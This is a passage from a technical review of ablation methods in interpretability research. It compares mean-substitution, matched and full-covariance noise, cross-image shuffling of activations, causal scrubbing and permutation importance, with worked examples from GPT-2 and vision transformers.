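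For some purposes one reference set is clearly better. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) wanted GPT-2 Small to produce less toxic text without losing its other abilities. They replaced connections with averages over 10,000 samples of general web text, which approximated the training data. An average over toxic comments would have kept whatever those comments had in common, which they wanted to remove. Ablating 84 of the model's 11,611 connections lowered the average toxicity score of its replies to toxic prompts from 0.453 to 0.280 without raising the loss on ordinary text.

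*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) instead takes the average from a contrasting task. The model had to do off-by-one addition, in which the right answer is the sum plus 1. The experiment replaced the outputs of the heads thought to add the 1 with their average outputs at the final equals sign in 100 ordinary additions. These averages contain what the two tasks share but leave out the extra 1. After the ablation, accuracy was 0% for off-by-one answers and 100% for ordinary sums. Replacing the outputs with zeros gave the same result.

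Other recent studies use means mainly to check whether a result depends on the replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros in its main experiments, then repeats the experiments with averages over the target task's counterfactual inputs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares zeros with means, resampling and matched Gaussian noise, basing the last three on the task's own prompts. These studies do not share a standard reference set, so "mean ablation" may remove different information in each.

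An older comparison suggests that the choice of replacement sometimes matters little. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, tracked the heads of a small two-layer language model during training. They computed means on the same data they used to measure the loss, and compared mean replacement with zeros and resampling. The damage curves had mostly the same shape under all three. Resampling distinguished the types of head most clearly, but the practical differences were small enough that they used means by default.

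Parodi and colleagues averaged activations over ImageNet, which is general enough for their purposes because it contains many kinds of object. For their segmentation test, they used photographs from another dataset, Pascal VOC, but still replaced the register activations with the ImageNet averages. This also removed anything in the registers that distinguishes the average Pascal photograph from the average ImageNet one.

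### The size of the reference set

The result also depends on how many examples are averaged. Miller and colleagues examined a circuit for the two-name task, meaning a small set of components that supposedly accounts for most of the model's performance on it. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's original preference for the correct name remains. The researchers who first described this circuit reported 87%, using averages from about seven counterfactual prompts for each sentence template. Miller and colleagues found that the same circuit's score rose steadily as they added prompts to the reference set.

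They do not explain the rise, but sampling error is a likely cause. An average over N independent inputs still contains some of their content, and its expected squared distance from the true mean is

E‖μ̂ − μ‖² = E‖δ(x)‖² / N

The leftover content is therefore typically about 1/√N as long as the content of a single activation, or 38% for seven examples, 10% for 100 and 1.4% for 5,000. With a single example, the "mean" is the activation for another input, so a small reference set gives something between mean-substitution and resampling. Miller and colleagues found that resampling produced lower scores for this circuit than averaging over 100 prompts. In the DINO models, by contrast, increasing the number of images from 100 to 5,000 changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

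A small reference set can also make an ablation's effect look too small. If a test input is one of the N inputs in the reference set, its own activation has a weight of 1/N in the average. Li and Janson had an extreme case of this because their prompts differed in length. Only the longest prompt reached the last position, so the average there was that prompt's own activation, and the replacement would have changed nothing. They solved this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

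Replacing an activation with its mean can affect individual inputs very differently, even when the mean is estimated perfectly. In the two-name circuit, Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could vary by up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The average score was good even though the circuit did not match the full model on many prompts.

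*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives one account of how such variation can arise. It treats a replacement value v as a dose whose size depends on the pair of inputs under comparison:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here Δ is the contrast between the pair's activations, not the ablation gap, and m is the value at which the dose is zero. A balanced reference set puts the mean close to m on average, but the mean can still differ from m for a particular pair, and dividing by Δ magnifies that difference when the contrast is small. If the mean differs from m by 0.5, the dose is 0.25 for a pair with a contrast of 4 and 2.5 for a pair with a contrast of 0.4.

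## Replacing an activation with noise of matched mean and variance

Matched noise replaces an activation with its mean plus random variation of the usual size, which mean-substitution lacks. This variation is independent of the input, so the replacement is still a total ablation.

### The algorithm

The researcher records the activation for N reference images, as for mean-substitution. For each dimension i, they calculate the average μ_i and the standard deviation

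σ_i = √( Σ (h_i(xₙ) − μ_i)² / (N − 1) )

where the sum runs over the N images. Then, when the network processes a test image, the researcher draws a number z_i from a standard Gaussian for each dimension and writes in

μ_i + σ_i z_i

The researcher draws new noise for every image. Reusing one draw would make the replacement a constant, and the result would depend on which vector was drawn.

For a model with 384 dimensions, four registers and 12 layers, matched noise requires estimating 18,432 means and as many standard deviations. With the 5,000 images that Parodi and colleagues used, each estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 1% if the dimension's values are roughly Gaussian.

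If the researcher also draws the noise separately at each layer, the residual stream is no longer a running total across layers. For example, a register's vector after the sixth layer is then related to its vector after the fifth only through their means.

### Adding noise instead of replacing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added Gaussian noise to activations instead of replacing them. They did this as part of causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of the subject, the vectors the network starts from. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47% over 1,000 prompts, with ten noise samples each. They then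 restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back.

Noise of this size damages the model's answers but leaves much of the information in the embedding intact. As a rough calculation, suppose the 1,600 entries of each GPT-2 XL embedding are independent and have a standard deviation of σ. Two embeddings are then typically about 57σ apart, so the noise would have to move a vector about 28σ towards a wrong token's embedding before that embedding became the closer one. This would almost never happen, because the noise has a standard deviation of only 3σ in any one direction. A program that compared the noisy vector with every embedding in the vocabulary could therefore nearly always identify the original token. On these assumptions, the model fails because its layers cannot use the information that remains in such a noisy vector.

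*APEX* (2026) shows that adding enough noise to an activation can remove its information about the input. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, the outputs for different images converged on the same distribution as the noise became large. But noise large enough to hide the input also takes the activation far outside its usual range.

For one dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the main ways of using noise compare as follows:

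| Value written in | Includes the mean | Includes the content | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plus noise of 3σ | yes | yes | 10σ² |
| Noise of σ around zero | no | no | σ² |
| Noise of σ around the mean | yes | no | σ² |

Meng and colleagues needed large noise because reducing its standard deviation from 3σ to σ made the damage too small to trace. They also tried Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of real token embeddings, which did less damage than the 3σ noise but enough for tracing. Their description doesn't make clear whether they added this noise to the embedding or replaced the embedding with it.

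The large variance can affect which parts of a network look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. In tests of factual recall, the peak effect among the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. When the task was to choose between two names, the two methods identified different sets of attention heads.

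Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise pushes the model off-distribution. One attention head normally helps with the two-name task by attending from the second occurrence of a name to the first. Under added noise, it mostly stopped doing so and appeared harmful on two of their three measures. They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from added noise are illusory. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) still uses the 3σ recipe, applying it to models that send each token through only some of their MLPs.

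### Why the noise needs the right mean

Noise around zero discards the mean, as zero-ablation does. In the invented cat-and-dog network, unit h has a standard deviation of only about 0.08, so noise of that size around zero does the same damage as zeroing h. Noise around h's mean of 10 gives sums near 13 and 7, and accuracy stays at 100%.

In LLaMA2-7B, the mean of the largest massive activation is 18 standard deviations above zero, so zero-mean noise with the same variance would almost never come close to the activation's usual values. If replacing the activation with such noise ruined the model, we would learn no more than we do from zero-ablation.

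### Why the noise needs the right variance

Real activations are longer, on average, than their mean. The squared length of h(x) = μ + δ(x) is ‖μ‖² + 2μ·δ(x) + ‖δ(x)‖². The middle term averages to zero because δ(x) does, which leaves

E‖h(x)‖² = ‖μ‖² + Σ σ_i²

Matched noise has the same means and variances, so it has the same expected squared length. The mean has only the first term.

For example, a hypothetical activation might have 384 dimensions, half with a mean of +1 and half with a mean of −1, all with a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared length is 384 + 384 = 768, so a typical activation has a length of about 27.7. The mean activation has a length of 19.6, which is 29% shorter than that.

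Layer normalisation would rescale the mean to the usual length, but the constant part would then reach the next layer about 41% larger than usual. This is because the constant part accounts for half of the squared length in a real activation, but all of it after mean-substitution. Matched noise avoids this error because the random part takes up the share of the squared length that the content normally would.

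Matching the variance as well as the mean matters only when the activation's variation is large compared with its mean. For the massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, the squared mean accounts for 99.7% of the expected square, so matching the variance changes little.

Adding variance also has a cost. The noise and the content are independent, so their variances add:

E‖h(x) − (μ + ε)‖² = 2 Σ σ_i²

where ε is the vector of all the terms σ_i z_i. This is twice the expected squared error of mean-substitution. The noisy vector has a more typical length, but it is further from the activation that belongs to the image. If the later computation is linear in the activation, the noise can only increase the expected squared error in the output. It can do better than the mean only if the later computation is nonlinear and works badly without the usual variation.

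Matched noise tests whether the right mean and variance are enough without the structure the network learned. If performance is unchanged, the later layers did not depend on the image's content or the usual relationships between dimensions for that task. If performance drops, the later layers may have depended on either of these, or the random variation may have disrupted them.

### Correlations between dimensions

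Matching each dimension separately ignores how dimensions vary together. Suppose an activation has two dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so when one is high, the other usually is as well. Matched noise is sampled independently for each dimension, so one is often high when the other is low.

The activation's variation splits into two independent directions. In one, the dimensions rise and fall together, and in the other they move in opposite directions:

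| Direction | Variance of real activations | Variance of matched noise |
|---|---|---|
| Together, (h₁ + h₂)/√2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Opposite, (h₁ − h₂)/√2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

The noise has the same total variance as real activations, so its expected length is right. But it varies ten times as much as they do in the rare direction and about half as much in the common one.

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual such a vector is. It divides the squared distance from the mean in each direction by the variance of real activations in that direction, and adds the results. For real activations its expected value is 1.9/1.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2. For matched noise it is 1/1.9 + 1/0.1, or about 10.5.

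This matters if a later unit responds to the rare direction. Suppose a unit switches on when h₁ and h₂ differ by more than 1. If the activations are Gaussian, it switches on for about 2.5% of real activations and 48% of noise samples. A unit that responds only to h₁ would receive the same distribution of values from real activations and noise.

With more dimensions the discrepancy can grow. The expected squared Mahalanobis distance of matched noise is

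Σ 1/(1 − R_i²)

where R_i² is the fraction of dimension i's variance that a linear formula could predict from the other dimensions. In the example, R_i² is 0.9² = 0.81 for both dimensions, which again gives about 10.5. If R_i² were 0.95 for all 384 dimensions of an activation, the expected value would be 7,680 for the noise and 384 for real activations. The two are equal only if the dimensions are uncorrelated.

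### Rare values and clusters

A Gaussian can also have the wrong shape in a single dimension. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for the 1% of photographs that contain a bicycle and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1. Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance almost never exceeds 5, so it would not activate a later unit that needs a strong bicycle signal. The noise is also negative 46% of the time, which the real unit never is.

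Clusters cause a similar problem. For the invented indoor–outdoor unit, which outputs only +3 or −3, matched noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. This preserves the average square, but 26% of the samples lie between −1 and 1, where the real unit's output never falls. If later layers need the output to have a magnitude of exactly 3, the noise will still disrupt them, though usually less than a constant 0 would.

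### Matching the full covariance

A researcher can preserve the correlations by drawing noise with the full covariance matrix Σ. The usual method is to find a triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ, known as the Cholesky decomposition, and write in μ + Lz, where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. For the two correlated dimensions, this gives

h₁ = z₁ and h₂ = 0.9 z₁ + 0.436 z₂

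Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because they share z₁.

Estimating Σ takes much more data than estimating separate variances. A vector with 384 dimensions has 73,536 distinct covariances, and each register at each layer needs its own set. With only 100 reference images, the estimated matrix has zero variance in at least 285 directions. Even with 5,000 images, if the dimensions were independent Gaussians with a variance of 1, the estimated variance would still range from about 0.52 to 1.63, depending on the direction. The estimated variances of the individual dimensions would typically be off by only 2%.

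The decomposition can also fail if some direction has no variance. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), a study that adds noise to the activations of trained networks, avoids this by adding 0.0001 to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. It compares three kinds of noise: one with the full covariance, one with only the diagonal, and one with equal variance in every dimension. In the main comparison, it rescales all three to the same average variance per dimension so that none does more damage simply because it is larger.

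Full-covariance noise still has Gaussian tails and a single cluster, so it would not reproduce the activations of the bicycle unit or the indoor–outdoor unit. Shuffling uses real activations, so it preserves such patterns without the need to estimate them.

### Random and real directions in GPT-2

In GPT-2 Small, the covariance of the noise can greatly change its effect. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, gradually moved a residual stream activation away from its original value and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Moving it in random directions with equal variance in every dimension had much less effect than moving it towards Gaussian samples with the mean and covariance of real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel therefore used the covariance-matched samples as their standard random baseline.

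Directions towards other real activations had a still larger effect, which seemed to show that the model was especially sensitive to real features. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a problem with this comparison. A direction from one activation to another is

d = x_target − x_base

so a step along it also subtracts part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations, so that the original played no part in the direction. They tested about two million tokens in the sixth layer. With the new directions, covariance-matched samples and real activations had almost the same effect, and both had more effect than equal-variance noise. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier report that he had become less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

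The better baseline also changed the interpretation of errors made by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Wes Gurnee had found that these errors changed GPT-2's predictions far more than equal-variance noise of the same length, and had described them as pathological. That noise did not match the directions in which activations usually vary. When Lee and Heimersheim compared the errors with covariance-matched directions, the errors no longer looked unusually harmful on average, although the comparison varied from layer to layer.

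Subtracting the original activation is a flaw in a study of feature directions, but it is exactly what an ablation does. Moving all the way from x_base to x_target replaces the original with the target. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, made 1,000 such moves towards each of several kinds of target, in steps of 0.5. The real and Gaussian targets were about 40 units, or 80 steps, away on average. For each move, they recorded the step at which the activation after the last layer was changing fastest:

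| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Real activation from another prompt | 41.11 |
| Synthetic, with matched sparsity and angles | 43.48 |
| Synthetic, with matched sparsity | 49.61 |
| Gaussian with matched mean and covariance | 52.49 |

The synthetic targets were sums of directions from a sparse autoencoder. "Sparsity" means how rarely each direction is active, and "angles" means how similar the directions are to the strongest one in the sum. The model responded about halfway towards a real activation but about two-thirds of the way towards a Gaussian sample. Giglemiani and colleagues estimated the Gaussian's covariance from 32,000 activations, so a small reference set is unlikely to explain the difference. Synthetic targets that reproduced more of the structure of real activations gave results much closer to those for real activations.

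Predictions also respond differently to perturbations of real activations and of Gaussian samples. Heimersheim and Mendel found that they could rotate a real activation by about 40 degrees, keeping its length constant, before the predictions changed much. When they started from a covariance-matched sample, the predictions began to change immediately. Giglemiani and colleagues also found that these stable regions, called activation plateaus, were more distinct around real activations than around Gaussian or synthetic ones. A later report, *Activation plateaus* (2025), examines where in a network the plateaus arise.

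These experiments used GPT-2, so the difference may not be the same size for registers in a vision transformer. But they show that a vector can have the same mean, variance and correlations as real activations and still affect a network differently.

### Matching the size of a change

The same concern about size arises when researchers compare parts of a network. A large activation may seem important because of what it represents, even though any equally large change would have had the same effect. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) controls for this when it ablates a chosen set of sparse-autoencoder features. It builds a comparison set by adding other features in random order until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as long as that of the chosen set. Matching the number of features would not be enough, because some contribute much longer vectors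 than others.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies a similar control to an image model that combines attention with Mamba layers, which also pass information between tokens. It compares the damage from mean-ablating a block with that from a randomly permuted change of the same size. On clean images, the part of the damage specific to the block's content was typically about a quarter as large as the damage from the random change.

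The differences were clearer on degraded images, but their direction varied. On noisy images, mean-ablating some early Mamba layers lowered performance by up to 4.1 pp more than the random change did. With JPEG compression or defocus blur, the random change did more damage in most of the blocks where the two clearly differed. A reference mean computed from the wrong kind of image can hide such differences because it adds the same off-distribution error to both interventions.

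Matching size can remove an effect that seemed specific to one activation. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied how massive activations change during training. They took a partly trained language model with 51 million parameters, doubled the weights that produce its largest activation, and continued training for a few hundred steps. Training shrank the enlarged activation. When they set the same weights to zero instead, training restored the activation. Both responses were stronger than for a random entry whose weights had a similar overall size, as if training regulated the massive activation specifically.

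But the random entry's activation was much smaller, even though its weights were similar in size. McClendon and colleagues therefore made a second comparison that matched the change in the token's root mean square, which measures the overall size of its vector. In one copy of the model they doubled the massive activation alone. In another they enlarged the top 16 entries together until the root mean square had risen by the same amount. The first change distorted the vector's direction 11 times as much as the second, yet further training removed similar shares of the excess:

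| Change | Excess removed by training |
|---|---|
| Largest entry doubled | 73% |
| Top 16 entries enlarged together | 71% |
| Small random entry doubled | about 20% |

The pullback depended on the size of the whole vector, not on which entry made it large. Size also explained the low learned gain that layer normalisation applied to the massive activation. That gain was 0.69, far below the typical value of about 1.25, but the gains for the eight largest entries were all between about 0.65 and 0.84.

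This experiment shows that a control can match the wrong quantity. The first comparison matched the size of the weights, and only the second matched the size of their effect on the token. The experiment changed weights and continued training, so it does not measure the effect of overwriting an activation in a trained network.

A suitable match may also not exist. The 51-million-parameter model had several entries nearly as large as its massive activation. In the fully trained Pythia-410m, a larger language model, a few entries are much larger than the rest, and the biggest gap between neighbouring entries, ranked by size, is about 17-fold. McClendon and colleagues therefore do not extend their conclusion to models like Pythia-410m, where no ordinary entry is large enough to serve as a control.

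## Swapping activations between images

Cross-image shuffling replaces each image's activation with a real one from another image, so it keeps the correlations, clusters and rare values that matched noise can lack. It tests whether the activation has to come from the image being processed.

### The algorithm

The network processes a batch of B images together. The researcher draws a random permutation π of the numbers from 1 to B and, at the chosen place, gives image i the activation

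h(x_π(i)) in place of h(x_i)

The host image receives the activation, and the donor image supplies it. With four images and the permutation 3, 1, 4, 2, image 1 receives the activation from image 3, image 2 from image 1, image 3 from image 4, and image 4 from image 2. If the activation is a register, each host keeps its own patch tokens and [CLS] token.

The researcher doesn't have to estimate a mean or variance before shuffling. The shuffle changes only which image each vector is paired with, so the mean, covariance and every other statistic of the batch's vectors stay exactly the same.

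Shuffling is a form of resample ablation, which replaces an activation with the one from a randomly drawn input. In general, resampling can draw inputs from a whole dataset and use the same input more than once. A shuffle uses the activations from each image in the batch exactly once as replacements.

### The argument for resampling

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which proposes a way to test explanations of neural networks, makes a detailed case for resampling. It starts by arguing that when researchers claim a component doesn't matter, they rarely mean that the network never uses its activations. Researchers could test that stronger claim by replacing the activations with enormous numbers, but this would wreck almost any network.

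Replacing an activation with one from a random input keeps the usual distribution but breaks the connection with the original input. This directly tests the claim that later layers need nothing specific to the input from the activations, even if they need the usual distribution.

Replacing a component's activation with a constant can give misleading results even when the component carries no relevant information. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a model that predicts a number and happens to give higher answers when one component is fixed at its mean. Fixing the component makes the model less accurate if its predictions on the test data were already too high, so the component looks useful. The component looks harmful if the predictions were too low, because raising them makes the model more accurate.

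McGrath and colleagues, who studied a language model with seven billion parameters, call resampling "probably the most principled" of the usual replacements. Every replacement value has occurred naturally, so resampling is more likely to preserve features such as massive activations. Researchers can also control what the hosts and donors have in common by choosing which inputs to draw donors from.

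Redwood Research swaps activations between chosen inputs to test claims about what an activation represents. In one example, a unit supposedly represents whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Both 5 and 8 are greater than 3, so if the claim is correct, swapping the unit's activation between inputs that begin with these numbers should not change the model's performance. Redwood's causal scrubbing method makes all the swaps consistent with an explanation, throughout the network, and measures how much of the performance remains.

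Redwood Research applied the method to a two-layer language model's ability to continue repeated sequences. The initial explanation preserved 35% of the performance and a revised one preserved 86%, on a scale where 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers. One author later said he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret such percentages. A middling score could mean that an explanation was basically wrong, or mostly right but missing several minor factors.

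### Averaging effects instead of activations

Mean-substitution averages the activations first and runs the network on the result. Resampling runs the network on each donor's activation and averages the effects. If f(a) is the output for a given host when the activation is a, the two procedures compute

f(E[h(x′)]) and E[f(h(x′))]

Applying f to the mean activation gives the same result as averaging f over the donor activations if f is linear, but otherwise the two can differ greatly. In the invented example of the indoor–outdoor unit, the next layer uses the size of the activation. Mean-substitution changes that size from 3 to 0, while resampling leaves it at 3 because every donor activation has a size of 3.

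One donor may not be enough to judge the effect on a particular input. McGrath and colleagues found that the effect varied substantially between donors, so they used 15 donor prompts. Averaging over 15 independent donors reduces the random error to 1/√15, or about 26%, of the error with one donor. Measuring accuracy over a whole dataset requires fewer donors per image because the result already averages over thousands of hosts.

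### When the replacement is convincing

Replacing an activation with one from a different image can cause the later layers to produce a wrong answer. In Li and Janson's example with two labels, the classifier assigns all the probability to the wrong label instead of 50% to each.

The size of this effect on performance depends on the measure. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the intact classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99% instead of 100%, so that the loss stays finite. If the loss is the KL divergence from the original prediction, hedging at 50% gives a loss of 0.64. A random donor has the same label as the host half the time, for a loss of 0, and the other label half the time, for a loss of 4.50. The average is 2.25, about three and a half times the loss from hedging. Accuracy is 50% in both cases if the hedging classifier breaks ties at random.

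Accuracy can also suffer if the network has other evidence about the label. In another invented network, a register contributes +3 for a dog and −3 for a cat, while the patches contribute +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The network answers "dog" if the sum is positive:

| Replacement for the register | Sum for a dog | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 100% |
| Mean, or zero | 1 | 100% |
| Another dog's activation | 4 | 100% |
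| A cat's activation | −2 | 0% |

With equal numbers of dogs and cats, shuffling the register's activations between images gives an accuracy of about 50%. The patches contain enough information to classify every image, so all of the lost accuracy comes from spoofing, in which a false signal from the register outweighs the patches.

Li and Janson's measurements suggest that spoofing can be large in a real network. For GPT-2 Small on the two-name task, they ablated each attention head and MLP in turn and measured the resulting loss. These are the averages over all components:

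| Replacement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 |
| Activation from a random prompt | 0.0559 |
| Mean | 0.0405 |
| Activation from the same prompt with different names | 0.0296 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 |

Activations from random donor images did almost as much damage as zeros and more than the mean. This is expected if the loss g(a) is convex in the replacement a, because the average loss over many donors is then never below the loss at their mean. For the indoor–outdoor unit, the mean does more damage than random donors because the loss has two low points, at +3 and −3, with a peak between them.

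Li and Janson would count the extra damage from random donors as an error in measuring a component's importance. Redwood Research is concerned instead that zeroing a component can make it look irrelevant when the model normally relies on it. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a model that normally uses modules M1 and M2, but has learned from dropout training to use a third module, M3, when M2 outputs zero. Zeroing M2 therefore does little harm. Resampling M2 doesn't trigger this backup, so performance falls significantly.

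Both measurements of M2 are correct. The model relies on M2 when nothing is missing, as resampling shows, but it can manage without M2 when M2 is zeroed. If shuffling an activation does no damage, the later layers don't need it to come from the right image, and an activation from the wrong image doesn't disrupt them. Damage from shuffling shows that the activation influences the output, but the model may still manage without the information it carries.

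### Images that keep their own activations

A random permutation can give some images their own activations back. In a batch of B images, each has a 1/B chance of this, so on average one image per batch keeps its own activation, whatever the batch size. This makes the damage look smaller. If giving every image another image's activation would lower accuracy by 40 pp, the measured drop would average 35 pp in batches of eight and 39.8 pp in batches of 256.

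Shuffling with a derangement, a permutation that leaves nothing in place, ensures that no image keeps its own activation. About 37% of random permutations are derangements, so redrawing until one appears takes fewer than three attempts on average. A simpler method is to put the images in random order and give each one the next image's activation, with the last image receiving the first one's.

Drawing a new permutation at each of 12 layers gives each image more chances to receive its own activations. This would happen in at least one layer for 80% of images in batches of eight, and for about 5% in batches of 256. Even one such layer can pass image-specific information from the register to the other tokens.

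### Donors from the same class

Swapping activations between two photographs of dogs removes what is specific to each photograph but keeps what identifies a dog. Shuffling can therefore preserve class information if the classes aren't well mixed within each batch. Parodi and colleagues note that the strength of their shuffle depends on the batch's composition.

The classification test has 10,000 images from 1,000 classes, or ten per class on average. Suppose each class had exactly ten images and a researcher processed them in class order, in batches of ten. Every donor would have the same label as its host, so accuracy could stay high even if the classifier depended entirely on class information in the registers. With batches of 100 in the same order, 9% of donors would share the host's label. In random order, about 0.1% would.

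Small batches with a fixed balance of classes cause the opposite problem. If every batch contains one dog and one cat, a derangement always swaps the dog's activations with the cat's. In a batch of five dogs and five cats, the chance that a dog's donor is another dog is 4/9, not 1/2. The replacement then carries a little information about the host, so the shuffle isn't quite a total ablation. Drawing images at random, without fixing the balance of each batch, avoids this.

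A researcher can also choose donors from the same class to test whether the later layers use anything in the activation besides the class. But suitable donors may not exist for more specific properties. Redwood Research points out that web text probably contains only one passage with a particular first name at three given positions and a particular surname at three others. Swapping also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data.

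### Several registers at once

A researcher who shuffles four registers can take all four replacements from the same donor image or each from a different one. Using a single donor keeps the registers matched to one another, whereas with separate donors the result also depends on how well the network handles mismatched registers.

In a simple example, two registers both output +1 for half the images and −1 for the rest. The later layers ignore the sign but fail if the two outputs differ. Shuffling the registers together across images does no harm, but shuffling them separately makes their outputs differ for about half the images. The later layers need the registers to agree, but don't need information about the image from either one.

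The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* treats shared and separate donors as reasonable tests of slightly different claims. Separate donors test a more specific claim because they allow more swaps. The appendix advises against using a separate donor for every part of a network, because there is no unique way to divide a network into parts and some of the usual correlations probably have to remain for the network to work at all.

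### Keeping or breaking the donor's history

A register's vector changes from layer to layer, so a shuffle that covers the whole network has to specify which donor to use at each layer. To keep the registers consistent across layers, the researcher first runs the intact network and saves every image's registers after every layer. In a second run, the researcher replaces each host's registers after every layer with those saved from a single donor at the same layer.

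If the researcher swaps registers during a single run, using the same permutation at every layer can bring back some of the information that the shuffle was meant to remove. With two images, the first swap gives each image the other's registers. The next layer updates those registers using the tokens of the image they are now in. The second swap then returns the registers to their original images, with the updates from the other image included.

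Parodi and colleagues draw an independent permutation at every layer, so successive layers receive registers from different images. If the registers come from an earlier, intact run, each one is still a real activation. If the researcher swaps them during the run, each later register combines updates made while processing several images, and the network may never have produced such a vector from a single image.

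Choosing a donor image independently at each layer can make shuffling harsher if later layers need the registers to be consistent from layer to layer, or gentler if a false signal has to build up over many layers to change the output. As an example of the gentler case, suppose each of 12 layers adds +1 or −1 to the [CLS] token, depending on the donor. Using one donor for all layers gives a total of +12 or −12. With independent donors, the contributions partly cancel, and the total is typically about √12, or 3.5, in size.

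Redwood Research warns of the same effect in causal scrubbing. Sampling correlated terms separately reduces the variance of their sum, which can make an explanation look better than it is. If performance holds up under independent permutations, a test with a single donor image for all layers may still be worthwhile.

### A real activation in the wrong context

Two sets of ordinary activations can form an unusual combination. A register from a photograph of a kitchen and patch tokens from a photograph of a beach are each normal on their own, but the network has never processed them together.

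Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometrical proof that such combinations can be off-distribution. Let the natural states of a network with two activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

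√(r² + r²) = 1.41r

This point is outside the disc, although each of its coordinates is natural on its own. Grant and colleagues show that some swaps will leave the natural region unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In any other region, the value of one coordinate limits the others. For a shuffled register, one coordinate corresponds to the register and the other to the rest of the host's state.

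They also examined three existing methods for altering activations and found that all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution. They stress that this doesn't by itself invalidate the methods. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, a change v has no effect when Wv = 0. A large change can also be harmless if later layers use only an activation's sign and the change doesn't flip it.

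The change does matter if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. They built a network with three ReLU units that classifies an input as A if the units' outputs sum to a positive number. Natural class A inputs activate only the first or the second unit, and class B inputs activate none. When they added the average difference between the classes to one class B input, the network classified it as A, as expected, but the whole score of 0.5 came from the third unit, which no natural input had activated.

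Grant and colleagues extended the example with a context value that could push the network towards a third class, C. Without the intervention, the network chose C only if this value exceeded 1. After the intervention, 0.75 was enough. A researcher who tested only context values below 0.75 would see no problem. They recommend measuring how far an intervention moves the activations from their natural distribution and testing it in varied contexts.

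### The dispute over permutation importance

Statisticians have argued about the same problem since long before anyone shuffled the registers of a vision transformer. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much a model depends on one of its input features. The researcher shuffles that feature's values among the examples and records the increase in the loss:

VI_j = Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

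Here yᵢ is the correct answer for example i and f is the trained model.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that shuffling a feature's values between examples can be highly misleading when features are correlated. Their simplest example is a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model give predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contains no pregnant men, so the measured importance depends partly on how the model extrapolates.

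They demonstrated the problem with simulated data in which the true importance of ten features was known. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and two of these were correlated with each other at 0.9. Linear models ranked the five about equally. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and small neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the three kinds of model agreed on the order.

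One remedy that Hooker and Mentch recommend is conditional replacement, which draws the new value from the values that are plausible given the example's other features. Ordinary shuffling is marginal replacement, because it ignores the other features. For a linear model with coefficient β, using two Gaussian features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the expected squared changes in the prediction are

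marginal: 2β²

conditional: 2β²(1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.9, the conditional figure is 19% of the marginal one. The conditional figure falls to zero as the correlation approaches 1, even if the model uses only that feature. Conditional replacement therefore measures the information a feature adds to the others, while marginal replacement measures how strongly the model responds to the feature, including in combinations of features that never occur.

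The other remedy is to train a new model without the feature, or with a shuffled version of it. In bicycle rental data, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining. Retraining avoids extrapolation, but it doesn't show how the original model uses the feature, because it measures what a new model can do without it.

The dispute continues in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, where Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) again reject unrestricted shuffling because of extrapolation errors. They propose three alternatives, including a conditional measure of how much a model relies on a feature, and report that these reduce or eliminate the errors.

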